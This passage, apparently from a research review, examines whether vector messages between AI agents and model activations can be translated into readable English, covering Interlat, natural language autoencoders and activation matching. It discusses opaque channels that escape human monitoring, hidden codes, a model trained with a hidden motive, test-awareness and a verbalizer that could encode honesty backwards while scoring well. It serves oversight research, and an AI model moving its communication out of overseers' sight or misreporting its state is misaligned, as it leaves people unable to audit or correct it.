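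Unlike the messages translated in 2017, these full-length messages come with a parallel text. The sender wrote a plan while producing the vectors, so the plan serves as a rough translation. It is incomplete because each vector also determines how likely the sender was to choose other words, and the actor might use that information.

Du and colleagues then trained a second sender to compress its messages. It feeds each hidden state back into itself as the next input and never produces words, so its messages have no parallel text. Shortening a message to eight vectors, less than 2% of the full length, cut the time to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.20. With these short messages, the Qwen actor completed 66.4% of seen tasks but only 60.5% of unseen ones, which is no better than with no message. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the system is harder to debug and monitor because people can't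 read the messages directly. To interpret the messages, they plotted them and found that those from different tasks formed separate clusters.

### What the survey and the causal study add

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on this kind of communication that appeared by July 2026. Some agents send hidden states, as in Interlat. Others send embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent input tokens, or key-value caches, the stored results that let a model refer back to earlier text. Liu calls all of these messages opaque and says people need additional tools to interpret them.

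The usual argument for such channels is their capacity. By Liu's estimate, one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. But the larger figure counts every digit of every number in the state, and Liu cautions that a receiver may not be able to use all that capacity. For systems that people need to audit, Liu recommends sending a short readable message along with the vectors. The message would have to be tied to the vectors, because checking the text alone can miss tampering with them.

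The causal study by Zhang and Emu comes closest to comparing beliefs in such agents. Besides accuracy, they measured how far the receiver's probabilities for its first output token changed when they swapped the right message for one about another problem. Like belief matching, this compares two distributions, but they cover the receiver's next token rather than the sender's situation. Large changes did not reliably go with better answers, so a message can strongly affect the receiver without being useful to it.

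Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. The content of the sender's message had helped the smaller model on GSM8K, but accuracy was still 2 percentage points lower with it than with the receiver's own message, a difference that could be due to chance. Even an accurate translation of such a message might contain only what the receiver could have worked out alone.

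### Turning a vector into words and back

In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a tool that composes its own descriptions of a language model's internal vectors, or activations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and in this one the compressed form is English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the procedure as follows:

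1. Run a text through the model under study and record the activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert h into the prompt of a second model, the verbalizer, as if it were a word. The verbalizer writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z to a third model, the reconstructor, which outputs a vector AR(z) without having seen h.
4. Train the verbalizer and reconstructor to bring AR(z) closer to h.

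Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. Their shared loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients don't pass through the words the verbalizer chooses, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

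Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations had an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the rebuilt vectors had an average error of 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read a text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B,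 an open model, joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires z to be readable or related in meaning to h. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. They prevented this with the warm start and a KL-divergence penalty for moving too far from its style. To look for a hidden code in the descriptions, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning.

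### Editing a planned rhyme

The rhyme experiment tests whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

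The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original's vector from the edited version's, then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activation at the line break. About half of the attempts worked, and the new rhyme was "mouse" about as often as "house". Some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

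This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a vector that affects the model in roughly the expected way. It is weaker evidence that the original description was correct, because adding a vector derived from text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

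A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized. Adding the resulting vector made odd answers much more common, although the edit named no number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture what the model believes about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading, that the added vector works like an extra instruction in the prompt. The state would then affect the choice, but it might be a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, rather than a belief.

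### False details

The descriptions often contain confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' term for false claims about the text the model has read. Some descriptions in the rhyme experiment quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

The descriptions are more often right about the general theme than about names or quotations, and false details are usually still related to the subject. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other methods.

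With more training, the FVE rose but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

The descriptions can still help find things to investigate. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor try to discover it without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

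### Comparing vectors instead of beliefs

Both methods judge a text by what a reader can recover from it. In belief matching, an ideal listener infers how likely each of the speaker's possible situations is, while in the autoencoder, the reconstructor recovers the numbers in a vector. These goals can differ because a fact that matters a lot to a person may have only a small effect on the vector.

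Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is +1 for a legal question and −1 for a cooking question. The second is +0.1 if the model is about to answer honestly and −0.1 if it is about to deceive the user. All four combinations are equally likely, and the reconstructor interprets English words by their usual meanings.

| What the description gets right | Variance explained | KL divergence of beliefs |
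|---|---|---|
| Topic and honesty | 1.00 | 0 |
| Topic only, with no mention of honesty | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Topic, but honesty is always wrong | 0.96 | infinite |
| Honesty only, with no mention of topic | 0.01 | 0.69 |

A description that is always wrong about honesty still explains 96% of the variance. Belief matching treats topic and honesty as equally important here and gives that description the worst possible score.

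Joint training raises the false description's score even further. If the verbalizer always wrote "honest" for deceptive answers and "deceptive" for honest ones, the reconstructor would learn the reversed code and the score would rise to 1. Belief matching rules this out because it takes each phrase's meaning from records of how people use it. In the autoencoder, only the warm start and the penalty tie the words to their usual meanings.

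Experiments on a real autoencoder suggest that it does handle details poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats training and human oversight as two different reference games. In training, the reconstructor only has to rebuild one activation, while a person overseeing the model needs to know which of several accounts of it is true. Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of that person, picking the account whose reconstructed vector was closest to the original activation.

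The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. As in the 2017 guessing test, a random alternative was much easier to rule out than a similar one.

The 60.2% figure may be too low, because Denamganaï assumes the original descriptions are true. If half of the changed claims were already false and the reconstructor was at chance on those, it would have been right about 70% of the time on the rest. Denamganaï also tested only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation, so the result doesn't show how well the descriptions convey a model's plans or intentions, which is where people would need them most.

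Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. They apply this to one of Anthropic's main findings, that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mention being tested much more often during safety and ability tests than in ordinary use. Making the test prompts more realistic reduced these mentions. This would happen if the model suspected a test, but also if its activations only registered that the prompts sounded artificial.

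Belief matching also can't separate two explanations that always occur together, as with large birds and coarse textures. Separating them would require situations where only one is true, such as a real user making an oddly worded request.

Two proposals address false details by changing the training. Denamganaï suggests rewarding descriptions that help a reader reject similar but false accounts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* proposes preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs.

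### Reading messages between agents

Natural language autoencoders read activations inside a single model, as do activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about an activation. No published study appears to have used either to translate the messages that agents send each other.

To translate Interlat's messages, an autoencoder would have to learn to read hidden states from the last layer, which Interlat sends, instead of from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. A full message contains around 440 vectors, so describing each one in 500 tokens would produce about 220,000 tokens for a single plan. Eight compressed vectors would need only about 4,000, but Interlat's compressed messages come from a model that doesn't write words, and they may be quite different from the activations the autoencoder was trained on. Methods that send key-value caches would need a different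 tool.

The reconstructor would at least let researchers test the translation on the agents themselves. They could turn an Interlat message into English, rebuild the vectors from the English alone and send the rebuilt vectors to the actor. If the actor still completed as many tasks, the English would have kept whatever the actor needs, although some claims in the English could be false. The failed replacement in the rhyme experiment suggests that rebuilt vectors may not always be accurate enough for this test.

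### Matching activations in the receiver

*Reflections on Neuralese* considers a more direct approach, which compares the activations that messages produce inside a language model. A model that reasons or communicates in vectors can usually read text too. If a vector message and an English sentence produce very similar activations in that model, they presumably mean the same thing to it. This approach needs no list of states or transcripts of people. It could also distinguish a faithful message from a deceptive one sent in response to the same request, as long as the two affected the receiver differently.

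The post lists three difficulties. First, one vector may replace several words, so the two inputs have different lengths and produce different numbers of activations, with no obvious way to pair them. The extra tokens also affect the rest of the network.

A possible solution is to compare the receiver's predictions after the original message and after its translation, while it produces the same answer in both cases. Interlat's training already makes a similar comparison by measuring the KL divergence between the actor's predictions after the vectors and after the plan in words. Interlat adjusts the actor while the plan stays fixed. A translator could instead search for a better text without changing the actor. Length might still affect the predictions, so it would help to measure how much they differ between short and long paraphrases of the same sentence.

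The second difficulty is that different inputs can produce the same activations. In the post's example, GPT-3 treats the string "guiIcon" as if it were "idiosyncrasy". Either string would match a vector equally well, but a person would understand only one of them correctly. This is the most serious of the three difficulties because activation matching measures what a text means to the model, while translation is meant to inform a person. Belief matching avoids the problem by using records of human speech.

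The third difficulty is that searching for text that produces a particular activation often finds strings that don't look like language. Autoencoders deal with this by keeping the verbalizer close to ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead scores each phrase in a set of candidates, much as the 2017 translator did. It derives a direction from the phrase's text and compares that direction with the activation. Both solutions exclude nonsense, but neither can provide a good match if English has none. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages lack words for some of the concepts models use, and proposes inventing new words.

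In a variant closer to belief matching, a researcher would question the receiver after it had read either the vectors or a candidate text. The researcher could ask, for example, whether the sender had found the key, and compare the probabilities the receiver assigns to "yes". Suppose this probability is 0.9 after the vectors, 0.85 after one text and 0.5 after another. The KL divergences are then about 0.01 and 0.37, so the first text is the better translation for this question. Averaging the divergences over many questions would give a score like q, with the receiver's own answers in place of an ideal listener's beliefs.

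The questions chosen would define the coarser state that belief matching needs, and the translation could be wrong about anything those questions left out. The answers might also be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. When asked to explain an answer about electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an explanation about brand names.
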